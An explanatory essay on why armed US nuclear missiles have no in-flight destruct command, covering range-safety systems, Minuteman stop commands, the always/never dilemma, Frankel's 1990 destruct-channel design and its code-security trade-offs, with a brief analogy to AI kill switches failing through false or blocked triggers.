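# Why armed US missiles have no in-flight destruct command, and what that shows about AI kill switches

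## Destroying a missile in flight: test missiles and armed missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent in about 30 minutes. The United States keeps about 400 of one type, the nuclear-armed Minuteman III, in underground silos in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. A few times a year, the Air Force test-fires an unarmed one from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California to check that the missiles still work. If a test missile strays, a range safety officer can blow it up by radio, a procedure called command destruct. An armed missile carries nothing that could receive such an order, and the United States cannot call it back or destroy it after launch.

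Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out this difference and proposed a destruct system for armed missiles. They still had no such system when Allen and Levin (2024) wrote *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. Allen and Levin say the omission was deliberate, out of concern that hostile radio signals could disable the weapons in flight. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles at the time of the decision, refused the device for that reason.

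### How command destruct works on a test flight

Test missiles start out the same as armed missiles, and the Air Force adds the equipment to destroy them in flight for the test. Grever's *576th FLTS missile handling team prepares ICBM boosters, destruct packages* describes how airmen bring a Minuteman III to Vandenberg from an operational base, remove a section called the raceway, and install a destruct package and linear explosive charges. Preparing the booster and the package takes about ten days.

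Ground radars track the missile in flight with the help of a transponder on board. The data go to a console, where the officer compares the actual path with the planned one. If the missile crosses a limit line, the officer sends a terminate command to a receiver on the missile, according to Schweiger of the equipment maker PacSci EMC.

The command is a simple signal. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, lists two common kinds, both sent at 420 to 450 megahertz. One is three tones in a set sequence. The other is an eleven-character pattern of tones, which Tow calls "secure but not encrypted," meaning that the pattern may be secret before the flight but the transmitter sends it in the clear.

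Grever does not describe the next steps on Minuteman, but NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes them for the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. About five minutes before ignition, ground controllers arm a safety device that otherwise keeps the explosives from firing. To destroy a booster, the officer sends an "arm" command several times, pauses for one second, and then sends "fire" until the charge goes off. The fire command discharges a capacitor into a detonator. The detonation runs along a fuse to a shaped charge, which cuts the motor's case open along 70 percent of its length. A solid-fuel motor cannot be switched off once it is burning, but cutting its case open makes it lose pressure and therefore thrust.

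Officers do use the system. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, a range safety officer destroyed its two boosters by radio. The date comes from the NASA history *The Challenger Accident*; Frankel's note gives the year as 1985. Frankel adds that the officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, during a test. On 1 November 2023 something went wrong with a Minuteman III over the Pacific, and the unit in charge of the range "safely terminated" it, according to Space Launch Delta 30's *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination*. The Associated Press's *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* (2023) says the missile "was intentionally destroyed". Such terminations make the news because they are rare. The Air Force had flown more than 300 Minuteman III tests by 17 November 2026, the date of the launch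 reported in the Minot Daily News' *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (2026).

### Half an hour of flight

The timing of a destruct command determines what it could destroy. Allen and Levin divide the flight of an ICBM from the United States to Russia into about 5 minutes of powered flight, 20 to 25 minutes of coasting, and about 1 minute of re-entry and descent.

During the powered phase, the missile is still in one piece, so an explosion on the booster destroys everything above it. The test kit therefore works in this phase, and Frankel notes that the missile would not yet have appeared on the target country's radar. But somebody must first detect the launch, establish that nobody with authority ordered it, and send the destruct command, and Frankel thought this could easily take longer than the motors burn.

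Once the motors stop, the missile follows an arc through space under gravity alone, so charges on the booster are useless. A destruct command would now have to destroy the re-entry vehicle, the shell that holds the warhead, and a missile may release several. Each would need its own antenna, receiver and means of destruction, either a conventional charge or, in one of Frankel's options, a deliberately weak detonation of the warhead itself, high above the earth. A signal that only disarmed the warhead would be cheaper and technically simpler. Frankel rejected disarming as the only method because the target country would still see a warhead coming and would have no reason to believe it was harmless.

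During re-entry, a layer of plasma (gas hot enough to conduct electricity) forms around the vehicle and blocks radio signals. Allen and Levin estimate that the plasma clears only a few seconds before detonation. An order to disarm might get through in that time, probably only from a satellite, but this method would be unreliable.

The equipment that the Air Force fits to test missiles would cover about the first five minutes of an armed missile's flight, when the authorities know least. A useful destruct command for armed missiles would have to work during the long coast that follows. That would require new hardware on the re-entry vehicles and, because of the earth's curvature, satellites to relay the signal.

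### Accidental, unauthorized and mistaken launches

People who argue for a destruct command often have different kinds of launch in mind. An accidental launch is one that nobody intended, such as one caused by an electrical fault. In an unauthorized launch, someone launches a missile deliberately, without an order from anyone who has the authority to give one. In a mistaken launch, the proper authority gives the order, but based on false information, such as a false warning of attack.

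The best-known scare over an accidental launch happened on 10 January 1984. According to Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp's *Launch Under Attack* in War on the Rocks, a fault in a Minuteman III's guidance computer triggered a message in the command center that the missile was starting its launch sequence by itself. The missile carried three warheads and was aimed at Russia. Security forces hurried to park a truck on top of the silo lid. The incident became public in 1987, when a spokesman at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming told reporters that if the missile had tried to launch, the vehicle "would have fallen on top of the missile", according to the Associated Press' *Armored Car Use to Block Missile Told* (1987). In the same article, the Air Force calls the launch signals false and the armored car only "an added precaution".

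The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real risk of a launch. Montoya and Kemp answer that the truck-parking procedure existed because people understood the risk to be above zero. But the Strategic Air Command's spokesman said in 1987 that local officials decided to use the truck because the malfunction was so unusual, which sounds less like a standing procedure. A second-hand account makes the malfunction itself sound ordinary. Dellinger (1987), in *Minuteman and Falling Trucks*, an internet forum post, reports that a brother who had commanded missiles at a Missouri base saw about one false launch warning a year there. None of this establishes that the missile could have flown, but it does show that the people on the spot thought it worth parking a truck, and that they had no means of stopping the missile after it left the silo.

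A destruct command would best suit an accidental launch, because everyone in authority would want the missile destroyed and would only need to find out in time. Modern warheads contain sensors that complete the arming only when they detect the motions of a real flight, but Elliott (2005) explains in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that these sensors give no protection if the missile launches by accident, since the flight produces the same motions. Some warheads also need a separate signal from a person, which an accident might well fail to supply, so the warhead might not work. The country under the flight path could not tell, though, because early-warning sensors cannot show whether an incoming warhead is armed, as Montoya and Kemp point out.

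Two officers in a Minuteman launch control center must turn their keys together, and unless a second center confirms the launch, it is delayed for hours. An unauthorized launch would therefore take a conspiracy, and a destruct command would help only if people outside the conspiracy, at a different location, held the code and could send it.

A mistaken launch is harder to stop, because the authority that would have to destroy the missiles has just ordered them to fly and must discover its error within about 25 minutes. False warnings have occurred. In November 1979 somebody left a training tape in place at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and the warning system showed 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way. In June 1980 a failed chip made screens there display 200 missiles instead of none. Allen and Levin use a Soviet case from 1983, when the officer Stanislav Petrov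 judged a satellite warning to be false. They write that if Petrov had passed the warning on and a retaliation had followed, his superiors would have seen their mistake within minutes. That is a guess, and it assumes that officers who had just launched on the evidence of one set of instruments would quickly believe another.

Some newer rockets carry an autonomous flight termination unit, whose onboard computer can destroy the rocket without a radio command from an officer on the ground. With such a unit on an armed missile, an enemy would have no command to imitate. But the unit can only check whether the missile is where it should be, so it would not stop a missile launched by two rogue officers, or by a president in error, if the missile flew its programmed course. The missile in the 1984 incident, if it had really launched, could have flown towards Russia exactly as planned.

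### Locks, and the two ways a stop can fail

The United States has focused on preventing unwanted launches. The best-known safeguard is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The military began installing PALs in the 1960s, first on weapons stationed abroad, where US officials worried about the allies hosting them. According to Elliott, the codes have between 4 and 12 digits and are usually split between two people. The early locks allowed unlimited guesses, but later ones limit tries, and the most advanced can wreck the warhead from within if someone tampers with it.

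A lock can also delay a launch in a crisis. Elliott repeats an account by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that the Strategic Air Command set all the codes on its Minuteman locks to 00000000 to prevent such a delay, and that the locks were not really used until 1977. The account calls for some caution, since Elliott also notes that eight digits match none of the PAL types the literature usually describes, and that the nature of the locks on silo-based missiles is unclear.

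Every nuclear force must ensure that its weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver discusses this in *Guarding the Guardians* as the always/never dilemma. Elliott describes much the same conflict as a trade-off between usability and security. Each lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it also makes the weapon a little less certain to work when ordered, because someone may lose the code or a bomb may destroy the building where the code is kept.

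A device for stopping a weapon must likewise always work when a legitimate authority orders a stop, and never at any other time. It can fail through a false trigger, which is a stop that no legitimate authority wanted, or a blocked trigger, which is a legitimate stop order that fails to take effect. A Federal Aviation Administration rule for rocket launches, reposted by CustomsMobile, covered both by requiring that interference neither prevent a termination command from working nor cause an unintended one. NASA wanted the shuttle's termination system to be at least 99.9 percent reliable, and reported more than 70 flights without a failure. That record is much better evidence about false triggers than about blocked ones, since on nearly all of those flights nobody had any reason to send the command.

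Termination commands have been triggered by accident, without any attack. On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a $45 million surveillance drone, rolled onto its back over California, shut down its engine and dived into the desert. Thompson recounts in *The Pentagon Capers* that a second Air Force team, more than 100 miles away, was trying out the termination command for another Global Hawk test. The drone was flying high enough to pick up the signal and could not distinguish it from a command meant for itself. FlightGlobal traces the transmission to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which was outside the area where the drone's operators had to coordinate frequencies. This crash and the inadvertent termination of a Strategic Target System vehicle in 2001 helped lead to the encrypted replacement that Tow describes.

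On a test range, a false trigger destroys a missile or a drone, while a blocked trigger may kill people under the flight path, so it makes sense to accept some risk of losing the vehicle. The risks are very different for armed missiles in a war, because an enemy who could cause false triggers at will might destroy a whole retaliatory force in the air. Leaving out the receiver prevents this kind of false trigger, but it also blocks every stop order after launch, including the one a president would most want to give.

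A destruct command would add to the missiles' attack surface, meaning all the points at which an adversary could try to enter or misuse the system. The new points would include the receiver on the missile, the transmitters and satellites, the stored codes, and the people with access to them. The missiles already have some such points. Elliott, again following Blair, describes how rogue launch crews could send false launch requests that would invalidate the whole stock of authentication codes. The missiles could not be launched for a time, and an adversary could use that time to strike. This would also be a false trigger, but it would affect missiles on the ground and its effect would be temporary.

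An AI kill switch is any mechanism that lets people halt a running AI system or cut off the computing power or access it needs. It can fail in the same two ways: the system may stop when no legitimate authority wanted it to, or keep running after a legitimate order to stop.

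## What the record shows about the American refusal

The clearest statement that the United States deliberately refused a destruct command comes from *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents. Schlosser wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) would not add a destruct device to operational missiles because it feared the Soviets "might find a way to detonate them all in midflight." Allen and Levin quote the sentence in their 2024 article but name no memo, meeting or date behind it. One sentence in a secondary history is weak evidence of official policy.

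There are some reasons to trust it. Schlosser got many secret documents declassified, and the National Security Archive, a nonprofit at George Washington University, has posted some of the documents behind the book, including a top-secret 1975 history of strategic command and control. Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, reviewed the book in *Mad Fiction* (2014) and attached 25 corrections and clarifications, one of them about whether SAC ever deployed a command post on a train. None concerns command destruct. Blair had served in SAC and might well have caught a mistake, but this is weak evidence because a reviewer can pass over a sentence without knowing whether it is true. He also complained that many statements in the book lacked citations.

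Schlosser wrote that nobody could alter, slow or stop the nuclear war plan once it was in motion. In one of the corrections, Blair answered that commanders could have sent a termination order setting a time at which the strikes had to stop, and that crews kept the special codes for it in the safe beside the launch codes. Crews could obey such an order by holding back missiles still in their silos. Blair mentions no way to stop missiles already launched.

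Allen and Levin support Schlosser's sentence with a remark by General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC during the Cuban missile crisis. By their account, Power objected that any means of recalling or destroying a missile in flight would have a "fail-disable potential" because "knowledge agents", meaning spies with inside knowledge, could use it to turn the weapon into a dud. But Allen and Levin refer to recall and self-destruction in their own words, and the words they quote from Power do not name a device. Power also opposed coded locks on nuclear weapons, and the remark would apply equally to a lock, since a spy who tampered with the codes could leave the missiles unable to fire. The remark is safer to use as evidence of how SAC regarded any device that could make a missile fail.

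### The stop command that Minuteman did have

In 1958 the Air Force chief of staff warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, that future radars would produce false targets, and that nobody would want to launch missiles that "could not be turned back if the alert were a false alarm." He proposed launching the bombers instead, because they could turn back.

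Three years later a committee under James Fletcher examined the safety of the Minuteman, which was about to enter service. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) shows engineers working through much the same problem as command destruct, but with a command that stopped missiles before they left the ground. Any launch control center could send an order called INHIBIT, which suspended a launch that another crew had ordered in error, in confusion or out of disloyalty. One appendix, drawn from a RAND study, points out that an enemy agent could use INHIBIT to delay a legitimate launch. For this reason a second launch order started the countdown regardless. The appendix suggests replacing INHIBIT with a reset that would take effect only after a few minutes, or with launch orders that would expire automatically.

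The committee instead faulted the design because the missiles stayed primed after a crew inhibited a launch, and a single further order from another center would then fire them. It wanted the missiles to reset automatically and the logic to prevent any single officer from blocking a launch permanently.

The committee also recommended a switch at each silo that would prevent ignition until the control center released it. A steady tone on a buried cable would hold the switch at "safe", and if the tone stopped, this safeguard would be removed and the missile would be ready to accept a launch order. The designers called this "fail-enabled". They preferred it to a fail-safe design, in which a single explosion that cut the cables around a control center would have disabled ten missiles.

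In the declassified text, which is partly redacted, the committee considers stopping missiles only before they leave the silo. It recognized that a crew might fire the first missile or two inadvertently, but its remedy was to stop the rest. So the report does not show that anybody refused command destruct. It does show that people working on the Minuteman knew by 1961 of the fear Schlosser attributes to SAC, and that in response they kept the stop command but limited it. A command similar to INHIBIT still exists. According to Blair, if only one crew votes to launch, the missiles wait for a timer to run out, and any other surviving crew in the squadron can veto the launch.

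### A decision, or a refusal that nobody examined

Frankel looked for an official study of destruct after launch and reported in 1990 finding none. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and of defense contractors, including RAND, Aerospace and TRW, and spoke with program managers at the Pentagon and elsewhere. Frankel also asked senior members of past administrations, among them former defense secretaries Robert McNamara and Harold Brown, former CIA director William Colby, and former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy.

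This is better evidence than a casual search that found nothing, because a defense secretary ought to know about such a study. But SAC kept much from its civilian superiors. Blair writes that until Caspar Weinberger insisted in the 1980s, senior civilians could not examine the "black book" of attack options that the president would use in an emergency. A SAC study of command destruct could have existed without McNamara or Brown ever seeing it. An archive search would also miss a study that was still secret.

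Schlosser's and Frankel's claims are compatible. SAC may have refused the device for the reason Schlosser gives without anyone comparing the danger of enemy interference with the danger of an unwanted launch. That seems the most likely reading, though it rests on one unsourced sentence and one unsuccessful search. If that reading is right, the word "rejected" is accurate enough but suggests a more careful decision than the record shows.

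The fear was reasonable. Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander in the Titan II missile force, was just the sort of "knowledge agent" that Power had in mind. He gave the Soviets launch codes and attack options, and Blair adds that the damage went far beyond Titan II because the whole nuclear force used the same codes. Blair also reports that a highly classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found an electronic way into the radio network that carried launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. Hackers could have taken remote control of the main transmitting site. Blair cites no document for this, but says the Navy took it seriously enough to change its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order.

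The Navy's case supports SAC's fear, since it suggests that outsiders could get into a radio channel for nuclear orders. But an intruder in that channel might have started a nuclear war, and the Navy kept it and added a precaution. SAC, if Schlosser is right, would not accept a channel through which an intruder could prevent a strike. One important difference is that a deterrent needs a way to order a launch but can do without a way to cancel one. Still, officials plainly did not demand perfect security from every channel. They might have demanded it from a destruct channel, as Bundy told Frankel in 1989, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

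Blair believed that the United States put the readiness of its missiles before their safety. The Air Force disputes some of the evidence for this. It told Congress that crews had never used the all-zero Minuteman code that Blair had described, but Blair (2015) stood by his account. His view of command destruct is less clear. Frankel thanks Blair, Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol for discussions but does not say which side Blair took, and Blair's review of Schlosser does not discuss command destruct.

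### The promise of 1971

By then, the United States had made a promise to the Soviet Union that a destruct command would have helped it keep. Under Article 2 of the Accidents Agreement, which the two countries signed on 30 September 1971, each must notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must then make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage."

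Frankel found it remarkable that the United States had signed this agreement and then, for almost two decades, fielded nothing that could destroy or divert an armed missile in flight. He found no sign that later meetings had changed the wording, and noted that the government's summary of the agreement left out the duty. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1980 that the agreement required "every feasible effort" to prevent an accidental nuclear war.

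It is harder to argue that the United States broke the agreement. Article 2 covers what a country must do after an accident and does not require it to build equipment beforehand. The duty also makes sense without a destruct command, since it would apply to a bomb lost in an aircraft crash. It is also hard to call a launch "accidental" or "unauthorized" if a president properly ordered it on a false warning. The agreement does show that both governments thought destroying a stray weapon was desirable. Frankel's complaint is strongest for a missile launched by accident, because the United States would then be obliged to make its best effort but would have almost nothing to try.

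### Weight, reliability and cost

Frankel also heard from retired submarine commanders, who were "extremely uncomfortable" with a destruct command, mainly because it would make the weapon more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more, and showed some preference for the destruct command if forced to choose. Frankel's explanation was that these locks can prevent a commander from firing, while a destruct command affects the missile only after launch. He hoped this difference might get round the Navy's resistance to locks, which its shipboard weapons still lacked in 1990.

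Frankel's answer on weight is fairly convincing. An extra explosive charge would reduce a re-entry vehicle's payload only slightly, and a designer might be able to use the high explosive already in the warhead. His answer on reliability is less convincing because he doesn't estimate how often a destruct receiver might go off by mistake or otherwise spoil a legitimate launch, which a submarine commander would want to know.

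Cost is a more serious difficulty. Most of the money would go on satellites and on modifying the re-entry vehicles, but Frankel gave no total. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union share satellites, with each country's secret circuits in a separate package, and admitted that locks for the Navy would be much cheaper. A government with a limited budget for nuclear safety could reasonably have bought the locks first, although they would not prevent a launch that the president ordered by mistake.

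### Twenty more minutes

The hardest dispute is about launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. As early as the late 1950s, the Air Force wanted missiles it could launch within minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The Pentagon later adopted a "launch under attack" posture for all its silo-based missiles, supposedly as a temporary measure, and has kept it since. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* gives low cost as the posture's main advantage and accidental launch as its main danger. In 1979 the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was already arguing that the warning systems were not good enough.

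Blair thought presidents had little real freedom to wait. SAC's planners assigned critical targets to missiles that had to leave their silos early to survive, so a president who waited would lose the means to carry out the plan. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, said that in practice the system drove the president "toward a decision to launch under attack."

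A destruct command would give the president the missiles' flight time, about 20 minutes, to find out whether the warning was true. Frankel thought this would also strengthen deterrence. An enemy might doubt that any president would launch on a few minutes' evidence, but would find the threat more believable if the president could still reverse the decision. Frankel cites an earlier discussion of the connection, the physicist Richard Garwin's 1979 article "Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability" in *International Security*.

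The same feature might tempt a president to launch sooner, or to "play chicken", as Frankel puts it, by firing missiles as a threat and planning to destroy them later. Frankel considers this unrealistic, given 40 years of nuclear history. But no president in those years had a missile that could be destroyed after launch, so the history is weak evidence of how a president would behave with one. The United States also may not need the added credibility. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply to Montoya and Kemp, argues that the present posture already creates enough uncertainty to deter a first strike.

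A worse problem is that if the United States launched on a false alarm, Russia would see the missiles coming and might launch its own before the 20 minutes were up. The president could then destroy the American missiles and still have a war. Garwin describes a similar danger in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), though he was not discussing command destruct. He says that after a Soviet first strike, the Soviets would fire their remaining weapons as soon as the United States launched back. Frankel wanted automatic hot-line messages to tell the other side what was happening, but its leaders would have to trust a promise from the country that had just fired at them.

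Frankel's design also has an internal conflict. To protect a deliberate strike, he proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receivers. After a launch on warning, the president could not send that code without giving up the extra time, so the receivers would have to stay on. If the attack turned out to be real, the missiles would have spent those minutes exposed to the interference SAC feared.

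### The proposal since 1990

In May 2001 the idea came up again as an alternative to missile defense. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reports that the former senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to put self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles, so that a government could destroy one of its own missiles if a renegade colonel or a group of terrorists launched it. Nunn reportedly thought this would be cheaper and more effective than shooting such missiles down. Cole's note is one short paragraph and does not quote Nunn, so it is evidence of little more than that the proposal was in circulation. As Cole describes it, the proposal avoids the dispute over launch on warning because it concerns only launches that the government never wanted.

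Allen, a retired four-star Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, go further. They want the president to be able to abort a mission "in case of accident or reconciliation", which would include a launch the president had ordered. They propose building the capability into the Sentinel, which is due to replace the Minuteman III at an estimated cost of $140 billion. A new missile is a sensible place to start because designers could allow for the receiver from the beginning.

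Allen and Levin do not dismiss SAC's original concern. They think officials have kept to it for two generations because they "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can protect a missile's hardware and software from an adversary. Most of their case for changing the policy depends on this engineering claim.

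## Engineering studies: could the destruct channel be protected?

Frankel had already made the same claim in 1990 and backed it with a design and calculations that readers can check. The design protects well against an enemy who tries to guess the destruct code, the secret number a missile would accept as the order to destroy itself, but less well against an enemy who steals the code.

### From launch to destruct order

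Frankel's process starts with detecting the launch. Sensors at the silo, a radar near the missile field or a circuit in the launch control center would report it to a separate destruct center. The satellites used to detect Soviet launches could also detect American ones. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch.

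People at the destruct center must then decide whether anyone with authority ordered the launch. Frankel wanted the people who fire missiles to be separate from the people who can destroy them, except at the level of command that makes the launch decision. If the president delegates launch authority to a lower level, the authority to destroy must go with it. Otherwise a center that had not heard of the change might destroy missiles that a general had fired legitimately. This could have spread the destruct codes widely, since Blair writes that successive Cold War presidents gave conditional launch authority to senior and even mid-grade generals and admirals.

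To destroy the missile, the center sends the code to a satellite, which relays it. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the earth's rotation, would cover most flight paths. Frankel calculated that the transmitter would need at most 12 watts, about as much as an LED light bulb. The formula is

P = 100 × N × 4πR² ÷ (G × A)

where N is the noise in the receiver, R is the distance to the satellite (42,000 kilometers, measured from the earth's center), G is the factor by which the satellite's 40-centimeter dish concentrates the signal (158), and A is the effective area of the antenna on the re-entry vehicle. That area is only about 8 square centimeters, because the antenna must pick up a 10-centimeter radio wave equally well from every direction. The noise depends on how fast the receiver has to read. Frankel assumed 50 different codes of 32 bits (ones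 and zeros), each sent six times within ten minutes, with long silences between messages. This comes to 160 bits a second and a noise of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. The factor of 100 is generous, since a signal 10 times as strong as the noise is usually enough.

The estimate looks sound, and the system could handle more codes. Power rises in proportion to the number of codes, so sending 400, one for each Minuteman III, would take about 94 watts. But the formula accounts only for the receiver's own noise, not for jamming. The target country would have no reason to jam the destruct order, though people who had launched the missiles without authority might try to drown it out with a stronger signal.

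The low power requirement also helps an enemy. An antenna that can receive a 12-watt satellite's signal from any direction can also receive a hostile transmitter's, so only the code distinguishes a real order from a forged one.

### Convincing the target country

Frankel wanted the target country to see the warhead destroyed, because its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. The United States would tell them the missile's position, time and trajectory so that they could watch for the explosion.

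A conventional explosive could break up the re-entry vehicle in a way that radar would detect. But Frankel pointed out that a country could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact and on course. Frankel's other option, a weak nuclear detonation, would be more convincing. The destruct command might make the warhead's explosives fire inefficiently, or shut the valve that admits tritium, a gas that boosts the first stage of the explosion, so that the much larger second stage would not ignite. X-ray detectors on satellites could confirm the detonation even at very low yield.

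This is good evidence that a warhead no longer exists, but the method is drastic. It gives a radio receiver a path to the circuits that set off a nuclear weapon, which designers normally take great care to isolate. A false trigger would also cause a nuclear explosion in space. Frankel does not estimate how long the other side's leaders would need to get the X-ray data and believe it.

None of this required new physics, and later analysts treated it as something the United States could build. *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Mosher, 2004), a set of slides on a RAND study, lists a destruct system for the coasting phase among the steps to take within five to seven years. According to *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), a Carnegie Endowment summary of a seminar, the study examined ten options in detail and was paid for by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private group that Sam Nunn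 helped to found. At that seminar, though, Mosher found a cheaper option particularly compelling, which was to put sensors outside missile silos to show each country that the other had not launched.

### Guessing the code

A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If a missile accepts 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random has about a 1 in 43 million chance of finding its code. If the enemy makes 100 attempts against each of 400 missiles, and each missile has its own code, the expected number of missiles lost is 400 × 100 ÷ 2³², or about 0.00001.

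If all 400 missiles shared one code, the expected loss would be the same, but it would come from a 1-in-43-million chance of losing the whole force. A worse drawback is that the first genuine destruct order would reveal the code to anyone listening, who could then send it to the other missiles. With separate codes, an eavesdropper would learn only the code of the missile just destroyed.

Frankel would limit the number of attempts by having the receiver listen only for short periods, at times and on frequencies that the operators change. This makes forgery harder but a blocked trigger more likely. A conspirator could use up the permitted attempts with wrong codes, or the listening period could end before the authorities had decided.

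Frankel is plainly right about guessing, and the limit may not even be necessary. The receiver in Frankel's power estimate can read 160 bits a second, or five codes. In 20 minutes of continuous listening, it could take in 6,000 guesses sent as separate messages, with only about a 1 in 700,000 chance that one was right. A 64-bit code would reduce that chance to far below one in a trillion, but it would require doubling the transmitter's power to about 24 watts.

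### Changing the code over an open line

Frankel also considered an enemy who listens in. If the center encrypted the words "destroy the weapon" in the same way each time, a codebreaker who worked out one message could recognize the next. A destruct code is a random number shared beforehand by the center and the weapon, rather than an encrypted phrase, so an enemy who learns one code cannot use it to work out the next.

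The operators would still have to replace the codes from time to time, in case a spy had copied them. In Frankel's scheme the missile generates a new code and sends it to the destruct center, using a one-time pad to hide it. The missile field and the center hold copies of the same random key. Equipment at the field compares the new code with the key one position at a time and writes 1 where the two bits match and 0 where they differ. Frankel gives a 6-bit example:

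| | |
|---|---|
| New destruct code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Key | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Number sent over the line | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

The center compares the number it receives with its own copy of the key, by the same rule, and gets back 011010. (Frankel calls the operation "exclusive or", which by the usual convention gives 1 where the bits differ. The method works either way.)

An eavesdropper who intercepts 010011 learns nothing about the code, even with unlimited computing power. Each of the 64 possible codes would produce that number under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely.

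The guarantee holds only if the operators use each key once. If they reused a key, an eavesdropper could compare the two intercepted numbers and see which positions matched in the two codes. So every change of code uses up a key, and somebody has to deliver a stock of keys in advance and guard it. The pad also doesn't show whether a number was altered on the way. An intruder who flipped one bit on the line would leave the center with a wrong code, and perhaps nobody would notice until the missile ignored a real order. A designer could add a check for alterations, but Frankel does not describe one.

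### Stealing the code

These figures don't apply to someone who has stolen a copy of the correct code. That person needs only one attempt, whether the code has 32 bits or 3,000.

Frankel thought that espionage at a missile field would do limited damage, because each field holds only a small part of the force and is already well guarded. The danger is greater further up the chain of command, where more codes are kept in one place. The president has to keep the launch codes close at hand, since an attack might cut the links to any distant store. But Frankel argued that the government could divide the destruct codes among several protected sites, because the president would most likely need them when no all-out attack was under way and communications still worked.

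It could also use a one-time pad to split each code between two sites. One site would keep the key, the other would keep the code combined with the key, and neither number alone would reveal anything about the code. Cutting a 32-bit code in half would be less secure. A spy who stole one half would have only 65,536 possibilities left for the other, and 100 guesses would have about a 1 in 655 chance of success.

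Requiring every piece makes the code harder to steal but easier to lose. Frankel therefore suggested splitting it into *m* parts, any *n* of which would be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 5 percent chance of harboring a spy and a separate 5 percent chance of being out of contact when the president needs it. With the whole code at one site, the chances of theft and of a blocked order are both 5 percent. With two sites that are both needed, the chance of theft falls to 0.25 percent, but the chance of a blocked order rises to almost 10 percent. With three sites, any two of which are enough, both chances are about 0.7 percent.

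The calculation assumes that a spy at one site gains nothing at another. The case of Christopher Cooke, the Titan II officer who gave secrets to the Soviets, shows how that assumption can fail. According to Blair, the secrets included the "flag word" that appeared in every order to carry out the nuclear war plan. Like the launch codes, the word was the same throughout the nuclear force. If the Soviets had understood it, they could have listened in and learned of an American launch order before the crews had finished checking that the order was genuine. The Air Force changed the word when the betrayal came fully to light.

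Cooke did not hold a destruct code, and one case is little evidence of how often such betrayals happen. But it counts against Frankel's confidence that espionage at one missile field would compromise only that field, which is true only if the fields share no secrets. A common code word is useful for a force-wide launch order because one message has to reach everyone, but destruct codes don't need to be shared. Changing the codes regularly would also help, because stolen codes would become worthless even if nobody discovered the theft.

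### The disable code

Frankel accepted that no arrangement reduces the risk of espionage to zero. His answer was the disable code, the second number that switches off the destruct receivers. The receivers stay on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once the president has irrevocably decided on an attack, the center sends the disable code, if necessary before the launch order. After that, even an enemy who has stolen every destruct code can't use them, because the receivers are off and nobody can turn them back on by radio.

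The disable code protects an intended attack well, especially if it is sent before launch, when an enemy cannot easily jam the cables to the silos. But it is another secret to guard, because a rogue commander who obtained it could switch off the receivers and then launch missiles that nobody could stop. Partly for this reason, Frankel would keep the code high in the chain of command, which reduces the danger but concentrates the secrets among fewer people.

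Disabling the receivers also removes the remedy for a mistaken order. A president who sent the disable code and then learned that the warning was false could not destroy the missiles in flight, just as a president today cannot. Keeping that remedy after a launch on warning means leaving the receivers on, so the force would depend on the secrecy of the destruct codes. Frankel nevertheless concluded that there was no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting the system on security grounds. That conclusion is too strong, because he never estimates how likely the codes are to be stolen.

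### Weighing an unwanted launch against a stolen code

A simple inequality shows how much depends on that missing estimate. It is an illustration, not something Frankel calculates, and the numbers below are invented. Fitting the channel is worthwhile if

U × D × H > W × S × L

On the left, U is the chance of an unauthorized launch over the life of the missiles, D is the chance that the destruct order works, and H is the harm that a working order would prevent. On the right, W is the chance of a war in which the country needs its missiles, S is the chance that the enemy has stolen usable codes, and L is the loss if the enemy disables the force.

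Suppose U is 1 in 1,000, D is 80 percent and H is one million deaths. The left side is then 800 expected deaths averted. If W is 1 in 100, S is 1 in 1,000 and L is ten million deaths, the right side is 100, so the channel is worth fitting. If S is 1 in 100 instead, the right side rises to 1,000 and the channel is not worth fitting. The two sides are equal when S is 1 in 125.

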